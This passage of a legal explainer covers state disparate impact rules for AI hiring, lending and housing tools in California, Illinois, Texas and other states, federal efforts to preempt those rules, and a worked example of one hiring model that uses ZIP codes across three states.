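In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which reminded businesses that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. The guidance binds courts no more than the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do, but the attorneys general can sue under their own states' laws. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* (2026) describes state attorneys general suing lenders under such laws, sometimes in direct conflict with federal policy.

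California has some of the most detailed rules on hiring software. Its employment discrimination law already covered disparate impact, and regulations that took effect in October 2025 expressly apply that law to automated systems. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

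An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. The amendment doesn't explicitly include a business necessity defence, so courts may have to decide whether the usual one applies.

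New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted general disparate impact rules in December 2025. The rules address automated tools and cover jobs, housing, lending and public accommodations such as shops. They go beyond federal law by including shops.

Massachusetts relies mainly on older statutes. Its attorney general advised companies in 2024 that the state's discrimination and consumer protection laws apply to AI, then used existing law to reach the settlement with Earnest. Connecticut's ban on blaming an automated tool removes an excuse an employer might otherwise offer when a vendor built the model.

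States are also acting on housing and credit. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade group, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have preserved or strengthened disparate impact liability in lending, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Whether a car-loan applicant has a disparate impact claim may therefore depend on the state.

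Texas's 2025 AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Under the law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent, which is close to the constitutional rule in *Washington v. Davis*. But the intent requirement applies only to claims under the AI law. Texas's general employment statute has its own disparate impact section, modelled on Title VII, and Texas employers also remain subject to Title VII.

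### Can Washington displace the state rules?

Executive Order 14281 told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. It also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices conflicts with state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs. The order singled out the Colorado law that xAI later challenged.

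An executive order cannot override a state statute, though the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation can. Congress has so far mostly preserved state law in this area. Title VII leaves state discrimination laws in force unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The government could use Scalia's argument to claim that a state disparate impact rule falls within that exception, but it would be odd to use Title VII to strike down a state rule that resembles Title VII's own.

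The FTC theory is weaker still for a hiring model. An employer that changes which applicants it interviews hasn't told anyone anything false.

HUD may be able to pressure states more effectively through funding. It pays state and local agencies to handle housing complaints if it certifies that their laws are equivalent to the federal one. The National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026) reports that 15 states and the District of Columbia sued HUD on 16 March 2026 over conditions it had attached to that funding. They allege that HUD threatened to withdraw certification from agencies that enforce broader state protections and barred funded agencies from pursuing disparate impact claims. They argue that the Fair Housing Act sets minimum protections that states may exceed (Orrick, 2026). If HUD wins, a state could keep its disparate impact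 law but have fewer people to enforce it.

### One hiring model in three states

Suppose a retailer uses one model to choose which warehouse applicants to interview in California, Illinois and Texas. Its inputs include ZIP code, because people who live nearby tend to stay in the job longer. In each state, the model selects 200 of 400 white applicants and 70 of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.70 and the gap in selection rates is about 3.5 standard deviations, so Black applicants in any of the three states could begin a Title VII claim.

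| Test | California | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare selection rates | Needed for federal and state claims; a court may weigh the testing itself | Needed for federal and state claims | Needed for federal and state employment claims |
| Check that scores predict job performance | Needed to justify the model | Needed under Title VII; state defence less clear | Needed to justify the model |
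| Look for a less discriminatory model | Strong reason | Strong reason | Strong reason, because of Title VII |
| Check whether ZIP code stands in for race | Useful | Urgent, since state law names ZIP codes | Useful, especially if someone alleges intent |

The retailer has the most reason to start with the ZIP codes. It could replace them with estimated commuting time, which is closer to what it wants to know, and then check whether the new input still separates applicants by race. Suppose the retrained model has an impact ratio of 0.84 and is as accurate as the old one at predicting how long employees stay. Using it only in Illinois would be hard to defend, because a Texas applicant could point to it as an alternative that the retailer had built and tested but declined to use in Texas.

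The company should introduce the new model for future vacancies and record what was wrong with the old input. Both steps matter more now that the EEOC prioritizes disparate treatment, because the agency may help a white applicant who alleges that the company changed its model to reach a racial target but would not help a Black applicant who alleges disparate impact.

An employer in California also has to decide who sees the results of its bias tests. If it keeps them privileged, as Workday did, it will struggle to cite them in its own defence, because a company generally can't use privileged findings as evidence while refusing to let the other side examine them.
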